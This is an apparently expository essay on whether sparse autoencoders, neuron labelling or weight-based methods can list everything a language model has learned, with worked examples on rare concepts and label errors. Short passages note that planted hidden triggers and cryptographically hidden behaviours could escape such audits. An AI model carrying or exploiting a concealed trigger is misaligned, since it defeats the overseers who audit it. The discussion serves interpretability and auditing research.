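Suppose a concept occurs once in every 100 million tokens of text. Avrahamy and colleagues used a sample of 2 million tokens to label and test the channels they found in neurons. A sample of that size contains the concept 0.02 times on average, and the chance that it contains it at least once is

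1 − (1 − 1/100,000,000)^2,000,000 ≈ 0.02

or 2%. The true figure is probably lower, because mentions of a rare subject tend to cluster. If every document that mentions the concept does so ten times, the chance falls to about 0.2%.

Losing one such concept hardly matters, but there may be a great many of them. If a million concepts were this rare and each mention took one token, they would make up 1% of all text. The sample would contain about 20,000 of those tokens, nearly all for different concepts, so 98% of the million would be absent.

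More text can help. A 95% chance of at least one mention takes 300 million tokens, and a 95% chance of three mentions, the minimum for Geva and colleagues' annotators to accept a pattern, takes about 630 million. Researchers often train SAEs on at least that much text, so a large corpus can cover concepts this rare. But a concept ten times rarer needs ten times as much text, and more text of the same kind doesn't help with subjects it never mentions.

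Adding targeted text takes far fewer resources, and it works for whole subjects. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) write in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* that Bricken and colleagues added synthetic text about biological weapons to an SAE's training data and reported that it learned more features on that subject. But someone has to think of the subject first, as with adding "Quito" to the toy network's corpus.

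Letting the model write the text avoids this. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which SAEs trained on model-generated text learned more consistent features from run to run. But a language model learns to imitate the frequencies in its training text. If it does so accurately, it will mention a rare concept about as rarely as that text did, so finding the concept will still take about as much text.

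Another approach starts from a unit and searches for an input that strongly activates it. This is easier with pixels than with words, but *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) describes a 2018 study that synthesised inputs for single neurons in a small model of images and language.

In the toy network with Paris and Quito, trying every token on neuron B would turn up "Quito", even though the corpus never mentions it. Trying every token on neuron C would turn up nothing, so C's false entry would stay off the list. The search has to use real tokens, because adjusting the residual stream directly would reveal that (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) excites C, although no text can produce that vector.

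In a real model, the search can't be exhaustive. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 3 × 10²³ sequences of five tokens, so failing to find an input that activates the unit doesn't prove that none exists. The method also needs a unit to start from. It can start from any of the network's neurons, even one that has never been active, but not from a feature that an SAE never learned. Optimised inputs therefore work best when the list of units comes from the weights.

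Leaving out knowledge that no realistic input triggers may be no loss, and this seems true of neuron C. But rare inputs can still be realistic. A model that processes 10 billion tokens a day would meet a concept that appears once in 100 million tokens about 100 times a day. And someone who has planted a hidden trigger in a model can type it whenever they like, however rare it is in ordinary text. An activation-based list may therefore be good enough for describing how a model usually behaves, but still be a poor basis for ruling anything out.

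### Concepts that the dictionary misses

Claude 3 Sonnet can name all the boroughs of London, but *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports features for only about 60% of them, even in an SAE with 34 million features. To find the feature for a concept, the researchers gave the model a prompt containing that concept and examined the five most active features at the last token. These prompts should have triggered the model's knowledge of the remaining boroughs, but the SAE had no features specific to them.

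Whether a concept gets a feature depends mostly on how common it is and how large the dictionary is. Researchers checked three SAEs of different sizes for features matching 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables). In each SAE, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature if its frequency per token was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. The largest SAE had about 12 million live features, so a concept had that chance if it occurred slightly less than once in 12 million tokens.

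By this rule, a dictionary would need roughly 100 million live features to include a concept that occurs once in 100 million tokens. The usual test for live features might still miss the one for this concept. The researchers counted a feature as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which would happen about 90% of the time for a feature this rare.

A dictionary may still contain information about a concept that has no feature of its own. Features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City, but someone searching a list for "New York City" would not find it. The SAEs also left up to 35% of the variation in the activations unexplained. However, a dictionary can also apply to kinds of data it wasn't trained on. The researchers trained these SAEs only on text, but some features also responded to images of the same subjects.

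These results don't show whether the SAE's training text or the model's matters more, because Anthropic's researchers used similar text for both. Kissane and colleagues separated the two by training two SAEs on the same layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. Each SAE had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens, one on text from the Pile and the other on conversations between people and chatbots.

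The two SAEs looked similar by the usual measures. On conversations, the conversation SAE explained 81% of the variation in the activations and the Pile SAE explained 75%. The researchers also tried to use each SAE's features to rebuild a direction that earlier work had linked to refusals, the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. But the Pile SAE needed more than 32 features to get closer to this direction than a single feature from the conversation SAE did.

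The choice of text mattered more than the choice of model. An SAE trained on the base model (the version before chat training) using conversations reproduced the chat model's refusal direction better than an SAE trained on the chat model using the Pile. Kissane and colleagues suspect that harmful instructions are too rare in the Pile to justify using one of the SAE's 32,768 features. They trained only one SAE for each combination and studied a single small model, so some of the difference could be due to chance. Still, a feature list from the Pile SAE would have had no clear entry for refusals, even though the chat model does refuse requests.

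A list made from weights alone also has this problem, because it too needs units. Single neurons mix concepts, and singular directions can combine two separate concepts into one. If the chosen units don't correspond to London boroughs, that list will omit them too.

### Different dictionaries from the same data

Two SAEs can produce very different lists even with the same model and the same text. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on a feed-forward layer of Pythia 160M. Both had 32,768 features and received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They differed only in their random starting weights.

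The comparison used an algorithm that pairs each feature in one SAE with a different feature in the other so that the total similarity is as high as possible. The algorithm ran once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors. A feature counted as shared if both runs gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the features met this standard. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

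Combining the lists from several runs still leaves out many features. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs, and about 35% of the features in each were missing from all of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of turning up in another run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. So the chance of reappearing varies widely between features, from almost never to almost every time.

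Many of the features that didn't reappear in the other SAE were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the most similar feature in the other SAE was unrelated. Any single run therefore leaves out features that a person would accept as entries. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, which is a problem because rare concepts need larger dictionaries. SAEs trained with the older penalty λ‖a‖₁ overlapped more than those with the newer TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of features active.

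Gerasimov and colleagues looked more closely at the features that don't reappear. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2 and counted a feature as reappearing in another run if the cosine between the decoder vectors was at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the dictionaries were smaller and the encoder vectors didn't have to match. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

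The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. Switching off unstable features also harmed the model's predictions far less than switching off stable ones, even when the researchers switched off four times as many to make up for the difference in frequency. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned substrings in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable features. Many of the entries that vary from run to run therefore concern fragments of words.

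Unstable features don't seem to be pure noise, because in every run they occupy much the same part of the activation space. Suppose that part has four dimensions. One SAE might use the four coordinate axes as its features, while another uses (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and three vectors that differ from it only in the signs of their entries, with all four at right angles to one another. Every cosine between the two sets is 0.5 or −0.5, so no features match, yet both sets can represent every vector in the space. The two lists then divide the same information differently, and counting the entries in either one wouldn't show how many concepts the model has.

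More data makes the lists more consistent. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations from Gemma 2 2B with SAEs trained on 500 million. The table uses Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared feature. BatchTopK is a variant of the TopK design, and ReLU is the older design.

| Training activations | Features shared with the 500-million version, BatchTopK | Features shared with the 500-million version, ReLU |
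|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

The SAEs trained on 5 million activations reconstructed the model's activations only slightly less accurately than the 500-million versions, judging by the effect on the model's predictions. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct activations well while most of its features are still unsettled. The real consistency between runs may also be lower than the table suggests. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the feature has the same number in both SAEs. That is unlikely unless both SAEs started from the same random weights, which would make their features more likely to match.

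The choice of training activations also matters. When Ghosh and colleagues chose activations that were as far apart as possible instead of at random, automatically generated descriptions of the features were more accurate in 79% of comparisons. But the SAEs were generally worse at reproducing the model's predictions. The selection favoured unusually large activations, so these SAEs were trained on a less typical sample of the model's activity.

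### Entries with the wrong description

A unit on the list may still have a misleading label. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels. For each sentence, they took the final vector at a special token that stands for the whole sentence, and called the vector's 768 coordinates neurons. For each neuron, they looked at the ten sentences from each source that activated it most.

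On the Quora questions, neuron 221 seemed to detect questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, its top sentences began with dates and described historical events. In the novels, some described people taking a document out of a briefcase, a business card out of a pocket and a walkie-talkie out of a coat. Someone with only one of these sources would have had no reason to doubt their description of the neuron.

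Neuron 221 was not unusual. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons, compared with 14% of the sets of random sentences. But the patterns depended on which source the sentences came from, and a neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four sources.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this by the layout of BERT's vectors. Sentences from each source occupy their own region of the space, and within a region, sentences with similar content lie close together. The sentences furthest along almost any direction therefore tend to be neighbours with something in common. Both annotators found patterns in 82% of the sentence sets from random directions, which supports this explanation. Annotators differed greatly in how readily they saw patterns.

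The study's neurons are coordinates of the residual stream, which have no special role in a transformer, so it's not surprising that random directions did just as well. Neurons in a feed-forward layer may be more consistent, because each has its own non-linear function. Still, some of the meanings found in BERT's coordinates held in all four sources. The researchers tested whether common tokens became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This was true of 23–30% of neuron–token pairs in any single source and of about 2% in all four at once, which is still far more than chance would produce.

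Learned features can have the same problem. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* tests features from Gemma 2 that indicate whether the model recognises a question as answerable. Features that worked on one dataset transferred inconsistently to others. In a forum post, *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a reader objects to names such as "the Golden Gate Bridge feature", saying that most of the text that activates this feature has nothing to do with the bridge. Such names come from the text that activates a feature most strongly, and text that activates it less strongly can be about something else. This may be why ROTATE's summaries had their clearest advantage over activation-based descriptions on moderately activating passages.

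More varied text can help, because a pattern that holds across different kinds of text is less likely to be an accident of one source. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), which studies neurons that promote one particular next token, the top passages for each neuron came from at least two parts of the Pile. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron activated most strongly in only one kind of text.

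A description written from the weights can also be wrong, because people can see patterns where there are none, as annotators did in the top tokens of random vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing interpretations on several datasets, which would also expose bad labels derived from the weights. Correcting a description therefore requires more inputs, even if it was written from the weights alone.

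## Whether weights can supply a complete list

Activation-based lists leave things out, but a list made from the weights could still be worse. The argument for weights also assumes that the weights determine everything a network has learned, and that some method can list it all from them.

### Fixed by the weights but not readable in them

A network's weights determine everything it has learned to do, but working out what it has learned from the weights can still be hard. The only known way to answer some questions about a network is to run it.

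Suppose two networks play chess against each other. Their weights and the rules of chess determine how often each one wins, but nobody knows how to calculate the win rate from the weights, so people let the networks play many games and count the wins. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* to illustrate a conjecture they call bold. They think that someone who knew how training had produced the weights could estimate the win rate by reasoning about the two networks' strategies, and do so as well as by playing many games.

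The Alignment Research Center (ARC) blog post *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a logic circuit that takes 100 bits as input and outputs 0 or 1. Someone who studies the wiring might discover that only the first 10 bits affect the output. This insight reduces the number of cases to check from 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) to 1,024. But suppose the circuit outputs 1 in 49% of those cases, and the difference from 50% is due purely to chance. Then there is no further explanation to find, and the only way to get the 49% is to run the circuit on all 1,024 cases. Nanda and colleagues suspected something similar of the layers that match athletes' names to their sports, which they failed to break down into readable steps.

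### Answers that have no entry

A network works out some of its answers when asked instead of storing them. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers. Even by the higher of the two capacity estimates, 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can memorise only about 29 billion bits. If it can add any two ten-digit numbers, it must be calculating the sums. An inventory of its weights could therefore include the procedure for addition but not all the answers.

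A model can derive many facts from others that it stores. For example, a model that stores the latitudes of 200 capital cities can compute which city is further north in each of the 19,900 possible pairs.

Whether a model can combine two stored facts also depends on which layers store them, so two models with identical lists of facts can differ in which questions they answer. Suppose layer 3 turns "Dallas" into "Texas" and layer 10 turns "Texas" into "Austin". The model can then name the capital of the state containing Dallas. If the two layers were swapped, "Texas" would reach the residual stream only after the layer that turns it into "Austin" had run. The model would still have both facts but couldn't combine them in a single pass, though it could write out "Texas" first and then read it back.

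People often want an inventory to find out whether a model can do some particular thing, and a complete list of what is stored, along with the procedures, might not be enough to determine that. It is reasonable to define an inventory as only such a list, but this makes it less useful.

### Neurons that match no words

Even a list of the stored parts is hard to get from the weights. Most data-free methods describe a weight vector by the tokens it promotes, but some neurons don't work by promoting particular tokens. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies a group of these called entropy neurons.

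Entropy neurons are in the last feed-forward layer. Their value vectors are unusually long, but they change every token's score by about the same amount, which has almost no direct effect on the probabilities. Since weight decay shrinks weights that do nothing useful, the vectors' length suggests that the neurons matter. Earlier researchers disagreed about their purpose. One group guessed that they add a constant to the residual stream, and another that they regulate the model's confidence.

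Stolfo and colleagues applied singular value decomposition to the unembedding matrix of GPT-2 small. About a dozen of its 768 singular values are close to zero, so anything a neuron writes in the corresponding directions almost disappears from the token scores. Entropy neurons write almost entirely in those directions. They still affect the output because they change the size of the residual stream, and the final layer normalisation divides the stream by its size.

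Suppose the stream is (3, 4, 0), and the third coordinate has only zeros in the unembedding matrix. If normalisation simply divides by length, it divides this vector by 5. When an entropy neuron adds (0, 0, 12), the length becomes 13, and every token's score shrinks to 5/13 of what it was. Here is the effect on three tokens:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score without the neuron | 4 | 2 | 0 |
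| Probability | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| Score with the neuron | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Probability | 60% | 28% | 13% |

The order of the tokens stays the same, but the model is less sure of the first one.

To test this explanation, the researchers held single neurons at their average activation on 25,600 tokens of text and measured how much the loss changed, then repeated the test with the normalisation factor frozen. Freezing it made no significant difference for 100 random neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed a substantial part of the change in loss, and in some cases most of it. They found entropy neurons in five model families, including Llama 2 7B. When a passage starts to repeat, these neurons make the model less confident that the repetition will continue, which limits the loss if it doesn't.

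This is only partly a failure of reading weights. Anyone can find candidate neurons without data by computing how much of each value vector lies in the weakest directions of the unembedding matrix. Some activation-based methods would miss these neurons too, because they treat the normalisation factor as a constant. But the weights only narrowed down what the neurons might do, and determining what they did required running the model. The calculation is also less informative in earlier layers, where a neuron that writes in these weak directions may be passing information to a later layer instead.

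The researchers found a second group, token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. When the model is uncertain, these neurons can move its predictions towards overall token frequencies. The effect is spread across the whole vocabulary, so a list of the top 30 tokens would not show it.

### Features that depend on context

A feature can also have a clear meaning without a fixed set of tokens. Golimblevskaia and colleagues describe a feature in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B that is active on things the text has already mentioned or marks with words such as "the", "this", "former" or "latter". Almost any noun can be used this way, so no list of nouns describes the feature.

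The researchers needed a second method, CircuitLens, to find this out. It runs the model on a text collection and uses attention patterns to identify which earlier tokens made a feature active. It then hides the other tokens and groups the passages by the route through which the feature became active, and a language model describes each group. Features in layer 7 had an average of 4.5 groups. The descriptions were best when the researchers chose passages from a collection of 2.3 billion tokens, but a collection of 24 million gave competitive results.

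CircuitLens can also find effects that are hard to guess from what activates a feature. One feature in layer 21 activates on "on" and certain verbs, but it mainly produces phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on".

The model can recognise a reference to something earlier in the text, so its weights must contain whatever makes this possible. But this ability depends on several attention heads and on what they attend to, which varies with the text. Golimblevskaia and colleagues conclude that much of a transformer's behaviour can't be interpreted from the weights alone. They also say that removing CircuitLens's need for a dataset remains difficult.

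### Inputs that can never occur

A weight vector defines a response to every possible direction in the residual stream, but text produces only some of those directions. A list made from weights can therefore contain false entries, such as neuron C in the toy network and the interference between learned features. Removing such an entry with certainty would require showing that no input can activate the unit.

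That can be extremely hard even when every weight is easy to read. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be 1 if Ann, Bob and Cara come to dinner, and 0 if they stay at home. Two ReLU neurons each represent a rule and fire when the guest list breaks it:

r₁ = ReLU(1 − a − b), for "Ann or Bob must come"

r₂ = ReLU(b + c − 1), for "Bob and Cara can't both come"

A neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(1 − r₁ − r₂), so it fires only if the guest list breaks no rule. It can fire, for example, when Ann comes alone.

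With 300 guests and more than a thousand rules, each involving three people, anyone could still read all the rules from the weights. But to find out whether the last neuron can ever fire, they would have to determine whether any guest list satisfies every rule. This is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. Every known method takes exponentially long in the worst cases, and most computer scientists believe that no method can avoid this. Trying every guest list would take 2³⁰⁰ runs of the network, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A method that could always determine whether a neuron in a ReLU network can fire would also solve this problem.

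Cryptographic work cited by Kabra and colleagues also shows that someone can hide a behaviour in a network so that no efficient method can trigger it.

These results concern worst cases, and ordinary training may not produce such networks. A trained network's structure exists because it helped with the training task, not because someone designed it to be hard to analyse. Structure can make a question much easier to answer. In an example from ARC, a behaviour occurs only when three independent conditions hold, each true for one input in a million, so it occurs once in 10¹⁸ inputs. Finding it by random testing would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the three conditions separately takes only about 3 million. This works only if the conditions are independent, which someone would have to learn from the network's structure.

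ARC predicts, but has not shown, that its methods will do much better on trained networks than the worst-case guarantees it hopes to prove, so the satisfiability problem doesn't rule out reading ordinary networks. An inventory could also contain estimates rather than certainties.

### Estimating behaviour without samples

Wu and colleagues estimate how often a network does something without running it on any particular input. They calculate how the weights transform the whole distribution of inputs, one layer at a time, whereas the usual method is to run the network on many random inputs and count.

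Take a single ReLU neuron with weights 3 and 4, whose two inputs are independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The weighted sum has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. The average of ReLU(z) for such a sum is known exactly:

5 / √(2π) ≈ 1.99

Running the neuron on 100 random inputs would typically give an answer that is off by about 0.3.

In later layers, the numbers are no longer normally distributed or independent, so the method also tracks quantities called cumulants. The first two orders are the averages and the covariances (how much pairs of neurons vary together), and higher orders measure how the distribution departs from a normal one. Tracking more cumulants usually makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

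Wu and colleagues tested the method on ReLU networks with random weights and 256 neurons per layer. For the same number of arithmetic operations, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 in networks with two hidden layers, and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the version that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling. When compared by running time, sampling often did better because the researchers hadn't optimised their code for the hardware.

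The results for rare events are more relevant to what activation-based lists miss. The method estimated the probability of some events that occur about once in 570,000 inputs, with an error below 30%, using about as much computation as running the network on 5,695 inputs. A random sample of 5,695 inputs would have a 1% chance of containing such an event. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, which summarises the paper, describes this as reading properties of the network's behaviour directly from its weights.

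A network with random weights hasn't learned anything, so it contains no knowledge to list. According to ARC, specific higher-order departures from a normal distribution can matter much more in trained networks, and the present method doesn't track them. ARC suspects that the method will need additional "advice" about which ones to track, updated at every training step. ARC also says its plan still needs tools that identify structure as training adds it to the weights. Wu and colleagues say that handling trained networks will probably require access to the training trajectory, the record of how the weights changed. Someone who downloads a finished model usually has no such record, so even if this approach succeeds, the final weights might not be enough.

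The method also needs a formula for the distribution of inputs, such as the one for a normal distribution. English text has no such formula. Researchers have only examples of it, and Wu and colleagues list this as another open problem. A language model's weights don't describe the text that people will type into it.

The method produces a number, not a list of what the model knows. ARC expects that a full explanation of a trained network could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, so an algorithm would read it to answer questions. An auditor could ask how often a model does something dangerous and get a probability. But the auditor would still have to think of the question, just as someone testing a model with inputs has to think of "Quito".

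### The length of the list

Suppose these problems were solved and someone applied ROTATE to all of Llama 3.1 8B. It would produce roughly 69 million channels, about 23 million of them from the gate vectors (50 for each of 14,336 neurons in each of 32 layers). Computing those 23 million channels is feasible. Avrahamy and colleagues report 6.7 hours per layer on one H100 chip, or about nine days for the model, although their other timings suggest that it would take longer. But a person would need about 190 working years to read the 23 million channels at one minute each.

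The total number of channels doesn't measure how much the model knows, because every neuron gets 50 channels regardless of how many concepts it contains. Many neurons can also have channels for the same concept, so the list would contain duplicates.

Weight-based lists can be very long, but so can lists made by running the model on data. The largest sparse autoencoder trained on Claude 3 Sonnet's activations had 34 million features for a single layer. People wouldn't have to read the whole list, since a language model could label the entries and people could search the labels.

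But labeling errors matter more when searching a very long list for something rare. Suppose 40% of the 23 million labels are wrong, and each wrong label has a one in 100,000 chance of mentioning nerve gas. A search for nerve gas would then return about 92 false entries. If the model also had 20 real entries on the subject, fewer than one in five of the 112 results would be right. The 40% error rate is within the range found in the faithfulness test, where 29% of channels failed in layer 18 of Llama, the best layer, and about half failed in layers 4 and 8. Checking the 112 results would require running the model.

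### What "complete" has meant

The natural measure of a list's completeness is recall, the share of what the model has learned that appears on the list. Computing recall requires knowing what the model has learned. Researchers have mostly measured other things, some of which they also call completeness.

| What the score measures | Where it appears | What a perfect score could still miss |
|---|---|---|
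| Share of strongly activating texts that a judge matches to the right channel | Avrahamy and colleagues | Concepts that don't occur in those texts |
| Share of transcoder features with a checked description | Golimblevskaia and colleagues | Concepts for which the transcoder has no feature |
| Whether the parts add up to the original weights | Bushnaq and colleagues | Anything in the leftover component or in parts nobody can interpret |
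| Share of the variation in activations that a dictionary reproduces | Work on SAEs | Concepts that the text never triggers, or triggers very rarely |

ROTATE's matching scores are also lower than they look. Avrahamy and colleagues conclude from scores of 49–60% in their four main layers that the channels cover most of a neuron's top activations, but guessing alone would score 20%. If the judge recognises the right description in a share *p* of cases and guesses in the others, its score is

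p + (1 − p)/5

A score of 60% then means that it recognises the description in 50% of cases, and a score of 49% means that it does so in 36% of cases. Scores in other layers were as low as 36% (layer 8 of Llama), which corresponds to recognising the description in 20% of cases.

In parameter decomposition, the leftover component makes the list complete only in the way that a box labelled "everything else" makes a catalogue complete.

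Reconstruction scores have a different limitation, because they are averages. If a concept occurs once in 100 million tokens and a dictionary fails on it entirely, the share of variation the dictionary reproduces falls by roughly a millionth of a percentage point, which is too little to notice in a score of 80% or even 99%.

Some studies have measured recall against part of what a model knows. *Scaling Monosemanticity* used activations and found features for about 60% of the London boroughs that Claude 3 Sonnet can name. Elhelo and Geva's method, which uses weights, recovered all the attention heads that earlier researchers had identified for particular tasks in two GPT-2 models. These results aren't comparable, since one counts concepts and the other counts heads. Both tests also start from things people already knew to look for, so they can't show how much of the rest a method finds. There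 is no full list of what a model trained on web text has learned, and Avrahamy and colleagues, Golimblevskaia and colleagues, and Bushnaq and colleagues don't measure recall against one.

Researchers could use invented facts to build a known list to check against. They could train a model on 10,000 made-up biographies, ask it questions to confirm which facts it had learned, and give it to two teams who didn't know the names, one working from the weights and the other from activations on ordinary text. Suppose the model had learned 10,000 facts. The activation team listed 4,000 of them along with 1,000 false entries, and the weights team listed 7,000 along with 50,000 false entries. The list from the weights would be more complete, with a recall of 70% against 40%, but only 12% of its entries would be true, compared with 80% for the other list.
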